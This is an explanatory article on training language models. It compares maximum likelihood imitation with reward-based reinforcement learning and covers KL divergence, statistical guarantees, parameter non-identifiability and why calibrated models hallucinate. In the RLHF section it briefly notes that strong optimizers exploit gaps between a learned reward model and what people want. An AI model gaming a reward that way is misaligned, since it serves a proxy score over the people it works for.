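# Maximum Likelihood Training for Imitation: What It Guarantees and How It Differs from Training on Reward

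## Learning from examples and learning from scores

Maximum likelihood training chooses the model settings that give recorded data the highest probability. When the data come from a teacher, which can be people or another model, the model being trained (the student) learns to imitate the teacher by giving high probability to similar outputs. Most of the training of today's language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, works this way. Developers also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the student produces its own outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

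Imitation and training on reward require different resources. A developer with a thousand expert proofs but no way to check new ones can train a model by imitation but not on reward. If the developer has a proof checker but no proofs, only training on reward is possible. Which method gives the better model depends on how good the examples are, how reliable the scores are and what the model can already do.

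### A language model as a policy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole output then follows from the chain rule of probability:

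$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an output of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has probability $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36$.

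The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished output. They hold that this shared vocabulary makes training methods comparable, but not that language modeling simply reduces to classical reinforcement learning.

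We can often treat the entire output as one action, as Lambert (2026) does in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each prompt gets one answer and one score, and there is no next state. The step-by-step picture better fits agents that call tools and react to the results over many turns.

### The two objectives

Maximum likelihood training maximizes the average log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's outputs:

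$$J_{\text{MLE}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over prompts from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and the teacher's answers to them. In practice, it is an average over a finite file of recorded prompt-answer pairs. The logarithm turns the product in the chain rule into a sum with one term per token, which also keeps the numbers manageable. For example, a 1,000-token output with probability 0.9 at every token has a total probability of about $10^{-46}$ but a log-probability of about −105. The negative of the average log-probability is called log loss or cross-entropy, and training minimizes it.

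Reward-based training maximizes the expected reward of the student's own outputs:

$$J_{\text{reward}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ r(x, y) \big]$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one scheme. On factual questions that have an answer, a correct reply receives 1, an incorrect one 0, and an admission of not knowing 0.25. If a model would be right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$ for answering and 0.25 for abstaining, so answering is better only when $p$ is above 0.25. The developers did not have to write example answers to create this incentive.

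The formulas differ in where $\theta$ appears. In the likelihood objective, $\theta$ is in the quantity being averaged, and the outputs come from the teacher regardless of what the student does. This makes the training offline, meaning it can run on a fixed dataset. In the reward objective, $\theta$ is in the distribution that generates the outputs, so changing the student also changes the outputs being averaged over. Training on what the current model has just produced is called on-policy. Zhao and colleagues treat the source of the outputs as the main division among training methods, ahead of the algebraic form of the loss, because it determines which of the student's mistakes appear during training.

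### Where developers use each

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, is maximum likelihood training on an enormous body of text, with its writers as the teachers. The biggest model in *K2-Horizon* trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and then on about 1.9 trillion more of selected material under the same objective. The teachers are no longer all human, since roughly 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data are synthetic.

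A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Lambert gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which such a model may follow with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by continuing maximum likelihood training, with the same loss function, on prompts paired with example answers. Developers usually exclude the prompt's tokens from the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than user questions. They also use a lower learning rate. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak rate fell from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining to $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT. In robotics and control, the same idea is called behavior cloning, which means supervised learning on a fixed set of a teacher's actions.

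Rewards come mainly from human preferences or from checks on the answer itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Its output serves as $r$. Lambert treats InstructGPT (2022) as the founding recipe: SFT on about 10,000 examples, a reward model built from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then RL on 31,000 prompts. The reward model only approximates what people want, and Lambert thinks a strong optimizer will always find some of the places where the two differ. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from checking the answer, for example against a known solution to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a safety document released with the model, OpenAI attributes the reasoning of its reasoning models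 to reinforcement learning.

The two sources overlap more than their names suggest, because a "verifiable" reward can include a good deal of fallible judgment. For the reasoning tasks in *K2-Horizon*, fixed rules grade code and multiple-choice questions, but another language model judges mathematics and science answers when the rules don't settle them. For office work, a language model judges everything.

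There is also no standard order of stages. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model with RL, merged their parameters into one model, and then ran SFT on demonstrations to close the remaining gaps. The RL runs, done in parallel, took 4.7 days, and SFT took 8.6. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training each specialist with fine-tuning and then RL, and replacing a later stage of mixed RL with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student produces the outputs, as in RL, and a teacher model's probabilities for those outputs serve as the training target, as in imitation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar pipeline of SFT, RL with verifiable rewards, and then on-policy distillation from several teachers.

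### One prompt, four answers

We can compare the two objectives with exact numbers in a toy case. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and only A is wrong. The teacher's most frequent answer is A.

| Answer | Teacher | Starting model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. The teacher's support is A, B and C, while the starting model's also includes D. A real language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so Zhao and colleagues find exact support too broad to be useful. Their effective support includes only pairs of a state and a next token that occur with at least some threshold probability. If we applied a threshold of 0.10 to whole answers instead, D would fall outside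 the starting model's effective support, although the model produces it one time in twenty.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: $H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$. With natural logarithms, the teacher's entropy is 0.898, and a teacher that always answered A would have entropy 0. Developers sometimes reward entropy directly. The K2 Team added a small entropy bonus for two of its specialists to keep RL from narrowing them to a few stock behaviors.

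The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. With the teacher as target, the forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs. For the starting model it is 0.60 log(0.60/0.50) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.30) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.15), or about 0.069. D contributes nothing because the teacher never answers D. The reverse KL averages over the model's outputs, and it is infinite here because the model sometimes answers D and the teacher never does. If the teacher gave D a probability of 0.001, taken from A, the forward KL would be about 0.064 and the reverse KL about 0.166. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for missing something the teacher does, while reverse KL heavily penalizes it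 for doing something the teacher hardly ever does.

Imitation by maximum likelihood minimizes the forward KL. Lambert shows this by splitting the log loss into the teacher's entropy and the forward KL from teacher to student. In the example, the starting model's loss of 0.967 is the sum of an entropy of 0.898 and a KL of 0.069. The entropy does not depend on the student, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the KL.

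KL divergence also has a role in reward-based training, as a brake. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the expected reward:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[ r(x,y) \big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model from which the RL stage started, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. The KL term averages over the current policy's outputs, so it is a reverse KL with the reference model as target. A policy that always answered D would earn the full reward of 1, at a KL of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. Its objective would be 0.70 with $\beta$ = 0.1, which is better than the starting model's 0.50, but −2.0 with $\beta$ = 1, which is worse.

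Lambert describes this penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026, but the K2 Team used no KL regularization for any of its largest model's specialists. Results that depend on the penalty therefore describe some current systems more closely than others.

The expected reward in the example is the total probability on the right answers, B, C and D. The starting model scores 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50. Given enough examples and a flexible enough model, maximum likelihood leads to a student that imitates the teacher perfectly. That student would score only 0.30 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.40, even though its log loss would have fallen from 0.967 to the minimum of 0.898. The score would drop because training would have moved 0.05 of probability from C and 0.05 from D to A, the wrong answer. Training on the reward, by contrast, can raise the score above 0.50.

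The loss does not show this, because the reward is not part of the likelihood objective. If A were the right answer and the other three were wrong, perfect imitation would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.60, and training would produce the same model.

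## What maximum likelihood guarantees, and on what assumptions

The four-answer example assumed that enough data and a flexible enough model lead to perfect imitation. The proof is short, but it depends on conditions that language models only partly meet.

### From likelihood to forward KL

Take a single prompt and let $P$ be the teacher's distribution over answers. The training file holds $n$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_n$, each an independent draw from $P$. Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the product of their probabilities largest. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $n$ does not change which $\theta$ wins, so the same $\theta$ maximizes

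$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

By the law of large numbers, this average approaches its expected value as $n$ grows. Adding and subtracting $\log P(y)$ inside the expectation splits it in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[\log \pi_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[\log P(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right] = -H(P) - D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

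Reversing the signs gives the earlier split of the log loss into a fixed entropy and the forward KL from teacher to student.

It remains to find where the KL is smallest. The lecture notes in Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) use Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average:

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{P(y)}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{P(y)}\right] \le \log 1 = 0$$

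KL is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the minimum loss equals the teacher's entropy, and only a perfect imitator reaches it. The same argument applies to the average over many prompts.

A high loss alone therefore doesn't show that a student imitates badly. If the teacher's answers vary a lot, every student will have a high loss, even one that matches the teacher exactly.

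### One hundred answers from the teacher

Suppose 100 draws from the example's teacher give A 63 times, B 29 times, C 8 times and D never. If the student can represent any probability distribution over the four answers, its maximum likelihood estimate of each answer's probability is that answer's share of the sample. The typical gap between the estimate and the true probability $p$ is the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of draws.

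| Answer | Teacher | Estimate | Standard error, 100 answers | Standard error, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.030 | 0.0030 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these 100 answers, the student's average loss is 0.852. The teacher's probabilities would give 0.855, so the student fits the sample better than the teacher. On new answers from the teacher, the student's expected loss is 0.901, which is the teacher's entropy of 0.898 plus a forward KL of 0.003. The entropy is a lower bound only on the expected loss on new data. Training loss can fall below it when the student has fitted random variation in the sample.

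An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the sample grows, and asymptotically normal if its error, multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, approaches a bell curve. Stanford's *Consistency and asymptotic normality of the MLE* (2016) gives conditions under which the MLE has both properties. The samples are independent draws from a distribution in the model, and all distributions in the model have the same support. The true parameter lies in the interior of the allowed range. The log-likelihood is differentiable, and its slope is zero at exactly one parameter value. Then

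$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta_0) \to \mathcal{N}\left(0, \frac{1}{I(\theta_0)}\right)$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate, $\theta_0$ the truth and $I$ the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around the truth. For the question of whether an answer is A, the Fisher information is $1/(0.6 \times 0.4)$, or about 4.17. The standard error with 100 answers is then $1/\sqrt{417}$, the 0.049 in the table, and about 95% of samples of that size give an estimate between 0.50 and 0.70.

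MIT OpenCourseWare's *Maximum Likelihood Large Sample Theory* (2015) also requires the true value to lie inside the allowed range, not at its edge. Answer D violates this condition because its true probability is zero. The standard error of zero is right for this teacher, but the sample alone can't show that, because a teacher who answered D 1% of the time would still produce no D in 100 answers with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so its likelihood would keep rising as D's probability shrank toward zero, and no finite parameter setting would attain the maximum.

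Efficiency is how precise an estimator is for a given amount of data. The Cramér–Rao bound states that any unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average, has a variance of at least $1/(nI(\theta))$. Stanford's *Fisher information and the Cramer-Rao bound* (2016) proves this using the fact that no correlation exceeds 1. The slope of the log-likelihood has variance $nI(\theta)$, and its covariance with any unbiased estimator is 1, so the estimator's variance cannot be smaller than the bound. For answer A the bound is 0.0024, and the variance of the sample share equals it.

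Estimators rarely attain the bound exactly. Breheny, in *Likelihood Theory*, notes that an estimator can attain it at every sample size and parameter value only if it is the sufficient statistic of an exponential family, a class of mathematically convenient models. In other regular models, the MLE attains the bound only in the limit of infinite data. Biased estimators can beat the bound at isolated parameter values. For example, always guessing 0.60 gives no error for this teacher but is wrong for nearly every other one. Even with an efficient estimator, large models can require a lot of data, because adding unknown parameters never reduces the limiting variance of the estimates for the existing ones, and usually increases it.

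Invariance means that the MLE of any function of the parameters is that function evaluated at the parameters' MLE, so no new fitting is needed. The estimated odds of A are 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70, and the teacher's estimated score is 0.29 + 0.08 = 0.37, while the true score is 0.40. Invariance holds because rewriting a model in odds instead of probabilities changes how each distribution is labeled but not its likelihood, so the same distribution still has the highest likelihood.

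This property holds for the exact maximizer but not for a training run. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, considers pairs of weight matrices in a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. Doubling one matrix and halving its partner leaves every prediction the same but changes how training proceeds. For example, if a model's output is $ab$ and its loss is $(ab)^2/2$, the optimizer Adam might lower each weight by 0.01 in its first step. From $a = b = 1$, the output falls from 1 to 0.980. From $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$, which also gives an output of 1, it falls to 0.899. In a model with 123.8 million parameters, rescaling of this kind in the middle of training barely changed the loss at the restart, but by the end of training it had raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by 3.78. Periodically rebalancing the matrices brought the result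 back to within 0.02 of the undisturbed run.

### Why the guarantees do not reach a network's parameters

Consistency in the usual sense requires that different parameters give different distributions, a property called identifiability, which neural networks lack. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. One way is to reorder the neurons in a layer along with their connections, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has about $10^{2567}$ orderings. Another is to multiply the query weights in an attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other, by any invertible matrix and change the key weights to compensate. More data cannot show which version of the weights is the true one, because all of them give the data the same likelihood.

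Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, give a four-parameter example:

$$f(x) = \gamma + \delta\, \frac{e^{\alpha + \beta x}}{1 + e^{\alpha + \beta x}}$$

If $\delta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, the output is 1/2 for every $x$, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. Setting $\delta = 1$ and the other three parameters to zero also gives 1/2 for every $x$. Whenever $\beta = 0$, the Fisher information matrix (the version of $I$ for several parameters) has no inverse. The normality theorem uses that inverse as the variance of the estimates, so the theorem does not apply in this case.

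Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that, under mild conditions, the best-fitting network captures at least part of any relationship between input and output. But for many identifiable models, including logistic regression, they construct data with a real relationship for which the best fit is a constant. Their results concern squared-error regression with unlimited data, so they give little indication of how well an actual training run will do.

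Recovering the distribution is still a sensible goal when recovering the parameters is not. If two parameter settings give identical probabilities to every output, someone who only uses the model has no reason to care which one training found. The difference matters to someone who wants to interpret the parameters, and good predictions may not help them much. Pham, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models*, study models in which each observation comes from one of several unseen states. They bound the error in the states' centers by the error in the fitted distribution, multiplied by a factor that grows as the centers approach one another. This factor grows as the inverse square of the smallest distance between centers when four states form two well-separated pairs, and as the inverse sixth power when all four form one cluster. At a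 distance of 0.1, these factors are 100 and 1,000,000, before constants. Even in these models, which are far simpler than transformers, an excellent fit can leave the internal quantities very uncertain.

### Calibrated to the teacher, errors included

A scoring rule assigns a score to a probability forecast based on the outcome. It is strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. Log loss is strictly proper because, by the identity above, the expected loss of a forecast $Q$ when the true distribution is $P$ is $H(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$, which is lowest only at $Q = P$.

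Not every plausible scoring rule has this property. Suppose a forecaster's score were the probability that the forecast gave to the observed answer, with higher scores being better. With the example's teacher, an honest forecast would score $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$ on average, while putting all the probability on A would score 0.60. Under log loss, putting all the probability on A would give an infinite average loss, because 40% of the teacher's answers would have a forecast probability of zero.

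A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. The perfect imitator is calibrated about what the teacher will do. It gives A a probability of 0.60, and the teacher answers A 60% of the time. But A is wrong, and 0.60 is not an estimate of the chance that A is right. Always taking the imitator's most probable answer would lower its score from 0.40 to 0, since that answer is always A.

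The same holds when the data come from several teachers. If half the examples come from people who are right 90% of the time and half from people who are right 30% of the time, and the prompt doesn't indicate which group is answering, the ideal imitator is right 60% of the time, because the training objective doesn't favor the better group.

Calibration is also a weaker property than imitation. A student that ignored the prompt and always reported the teacher's overall frequencies would still be calibrated. But its log loss would be higher than a perfect imitator's whenever the prompt carried information about the answer, so training on log loss favors using the prompt.

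### A guarantee for finite data

The classical results describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit. For a fixed $n$, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use a bound on the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities:

$$D_{\text{H}}^2(P, Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

In this convention, the squared distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no output in common. Some texts include a factor of ½. The squared distance between the example's teacher and the starting model is about 0.060, and D contributes 0.05 of that. The reverse KL for the same pair was infinite. For the estimate from 100 answers, the squared distance is 0.0016.

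Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies that includes the teacher's own, so that the problem is realizable. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum likelihood policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$D_{\text{H}}^2(\hat\pi, P) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

To prove the bound, consider a candidate $\pi$ at squared distance $D^2$ from the teacher. Under the teacher's distribution, the average of $\sqrt{\pi(y)/P(y)}$ is $1 - D^2/2$. For $n$ independent outputs, the average of the product of these ratios is $(1 - D^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. Maximum likelihood can select $\pi$ over the teacher's policy only if the product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is also at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. Summing over all candidates at least this far from the teacher gives at most $|\Pi|e^{-nD^2/2}$, which equals $\delta$ when $D^2$ equals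 the bound. The probability that maximum likelihood selects a candidate farther away than the bound is therefore at most $\delta$.

The argument depends on the square root, and Foster and colleagues explain that it gives a guarantee even though log loss has no upper limit. A comparable bound on KL would need further assumptions. If the teacher answered D once in a thousand times, a candidate that never answered D would have infinite forward KL, yet it could easily have the highest likelihood on a sample of 100 answers.

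With a million candidates, $\delta = 0.01$ and 100 outputs, the bound is 0.37, which is not very informative. With 10,000 outputs, it falls to 0.0037. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event, is at most the square root of the bound, or 0.061. For a reward between 0 and 1, the student's expected score is therefore within 0.061 of the teacher's. In the example, that means a score between about 0.34 and 0.46.

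Language models formally fit this setting. Foster and colleagues treat next-token training as a case of this estimator, where $n$ counts complete outputs rather than tokens, so even a long output counts as one example. For training on prompts and answers, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives the same bound, with the squared distance averaged over prompts from the training distribution.

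A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 2.2 trillion complete outputs. Counting settings overstates the number of distinct policies, since many settings give the same one. Foster and colleagues have a version of the bound for infinite classes that replaces $|\Pi|$ with the number of representative policies needed to approximate all the others. For simple models with $d$ adjustable weights, that bound shrinks roughly as $d/n$. For large networks, the theory mainly explains which quantities matter and does not predict the size of the error.

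### When no student matches the teacher

Realizability is a strong assumption, since a student may be smaller than its teacher or see less than the teacher saw. Suppose the student in the example must give B and C the same probability. The student then cannot imitate the teacher perfectly, however much data it has. The estimate converges to the member of the class closest to the teacher in forward KL, which here gives 0.60 to A, 0.20 each to B and C, and 0 to D. The remaining KL is 0.052, so the loss cannot fall below 0.950.

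This limit follows from the same identity, because minimizing forward KL makes sense even when it can't reach zero. White (1982), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, is the standard reference for the regularity conditions, which include a unique closest member of the model family. Statisticians call the method quasi-maximum likelihood when they don't assume the model is correct. In a review of White's later book on the subject, Shalizi notes that the bell-curve approximation often holds even when the model is seriously misspecified.

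The usual standard errors are no longer valid when the model is wrong, because they rely on two expressions for the Fisher information that agree only when the model is correct. The "sandwich" estimator corrects this by estimating both expressions from the data. For example, an exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean. If an analyst fits one to data whose standard deviation is half the mean, the usual formula gives a standard error twice as large as it should be.

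Which member is closest depends on the measure. In the example, the closest member in Hellinger distance gives A 0.617 and B and C 0.192 each. The closest members under different measures can differ much more when a student that can form only one peak imitates a teacher with two. For misspecified classes, the bound of Foster and colleagues adds two terms that do not shrink with more data. The misspecification term depends on how close the closest member is to the teacher in chi-squared divergence, and the other term accounts for training that stops short of the maximum. In the example, the misspecification term is about 0.18, although the squared Hellinger distance from the teacher to the limiting estimate is only 0.027. The misspecification term is infinite if every candidate gives zero probability to something the teacher does.

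Other estimators avoid that problem in theory. *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators* (2026) proves that, for one such method, the estimate's squared Hellinger distance from the truth is at most a constant times the smallest in the class, plus a term that shrinks to zero with more data. However, the constants are large. A related bound in the paper multiplies the smallest squared distance by 1,002 and a logarithmic factor, so it is informative only if some candidate is within about 0.0002 of the truth.

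### Why developers use this loss

Forward KL belongs to a large family of measures called f-divergences, which also includes reverse KL, squared Hellinger distance and total variation:

$$D_f(P \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, f\left(\frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right)$$

Each convex function $f$ gives one member, and $f(t) = t \log t$ gives forward KL. The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) asks which of them a developer can minimize with only samples from the teacher, as in pretraining, where nobody knows the probability that a web page's author would write exactly that page. Written as an average over the teacher's outputs, the gradient is

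$$\nabla_\theta D_f = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \left(\frac{f(t)}{t} - f'(t)\right)\right], \qquad t = \frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

The developer can compute $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ for each sample, but not $t$, which depends on the unknown $P(y)$. $P(y)$ drops out only if the expression in parentheses is constant. Substituting $f(t) = t\,g(t)$ turns this condition into $-t\,g'(t) = c$, whose solutions are $g(t) = -c \log t + k$, so $f(t) = -c\,t \log t + kt$. The term $kt$ adds only a constant to the divergence, and convexity requires $c$ to be negative, so the only remaining choices are forward KL and its positive multiples. With $c = -1$, the gradient is that of ordinary log loss.

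The post concludes that developers choose cross-entropy for its practical properties, and that other divergences might give better models but would require more computation or new algorithms. That seems right, but cross-entropy is unique only within the family of divergences the post considers. The post notes that measures outside this family, such as squared error, remain possible. Squared error between the forecast probabilities and the observed token is also strictly proper, and a developer can compute it from samples. Developers also aren't restricted to cross-entropy when the teacher is a model whose probabilities are available. On-policy distillation, for example, can use reverse KL.

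## What the teacher's examples leave undetermined

A training file can lack an answer for three reasons. The teacher may never give it, as with answer D in the four-answer example. The teacher may give it so rarely that the sample misses it, as 100 samples often miss a 1% answer. Or the teacher may never have been given a prompt that calls for it.

More samples from the same teacher on the same prompts will eventually include its rare answers, but not the answers it never gives, which the student will learn to avoid whether they are good or bad. The extra samples also won't show what the teacher would do with a new prompt.

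### How much a sample misses

The missing mass of a sample is the total probability, under its source, of everything the sample doesn't contain. Suppose a teacher chooses among 1,000 answers with equal probability, and we record 1,000 choices. Each answer has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, so the expected missing mass is 0.37. On average, then, more than a third of the teacher's future answers will be ones that the sample doesn't contain.

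Computing the missing mass directly requires the teacher's probabilities, which are usually unknown. The Good–Turing estimate needs only the sample. It is the number of outcomes that occur exactly once, divided by the sample size. To see why it works, let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$. The expected missing mass after $n$ draws is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. Outcome $i$ occurs exactly once with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so the expected value of the estimate is

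$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

This is the expected missing mass after $n-1$ draws, and in a large sample one draw hardly matters.

If 20% of the entries in a file occur only once, about 20% of the source's next outputs will be new, but the estimate doesn't show what they will be.

### Why calibrated models make false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses missing mass to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. The theory concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data predicts. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source would be about facts that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about that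 much probability. But the corpus doesn't determine which of 365 dates belongs to which of these people, so nearly all of this probability falls on false statements. The hallucination rate is therefore at least the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and some small terms.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". They also related it to a simpler task, telling valid outputs from errors. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the valid outputs and $\mathcal{E}$ the errors, and suppose the training data contain no errors. The test items are half draws from the training distribution and half random errors. We turn the language model into a classifier by accepting any output to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then

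$$\text{error rate of the model} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate of the classifier} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the model and the training distribution in the total probability of the accepted outputs.

The proof covers the classifier's two possible mistakes. If it accepts 10% of all errors, each has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so their total probability under the model is at least 10%. If it rejects valid outputs that make up 30% of the training distribution, a model with $\delta = 0$ also gives 30% of its probability to rejected outputs. The valid outputs among these have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest of the 30% falls on errors.

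Log loss tends to make $\delta$ small. If we multiply the probabilities of all accepted outputs by a common factor and renormalize, the slope of the loss at a factor of 1 has size $\delta$. Whenever $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss, so a flexible model that has reached a minimum should have little miscalibration of this kind. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's graphs showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

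The finite-sample version of the theorem needs a lot of data to give a useful bound, because with $N$ training examples it subtracts $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ from the minimum error rate it guarantees. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, the guaranteed minimum for a calibrated model is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

In a direct test, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple language models that predict each item from the one before on 10,000 film records. As the share of records seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records among the models' outputs rose from about 0 to about 50%. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, although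 the reduction was statistically significant in only six of eight configurations.

The word "must" in the title of the 2023 paper is too strong for finished products. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise points out that models can abstain. But in a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), reducing a well-calibrated model's error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of its valid answers.

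Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that under the same main assumptions, any model that gives some probability to unseen statements will almost certainly give some to false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. If at most a million statements are true and a trillion are unseen, the chance that it avoids this is at most one in a million. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't help unless the model only repeats its training data. But they also make clear that the setting is artificial. A "fact" is anything the source could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate by writing a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia.

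The theory's most doubtful assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for science. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) shows that this assumption leaves essentially no room for discovery by any learning method. Yet models do make discoveries. The paper cites their contributions to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps, and to a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that blows up in finite time.

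Their version of the theory adds a frontier of unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If a quarter of the frontier statements a model produces are true, it makes one discovery for every three falsehoods there. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, and checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once consistently led to more discoveries. Removing rare facts to reduce hallucination may therefore also reduce a model's ability to find new truths.

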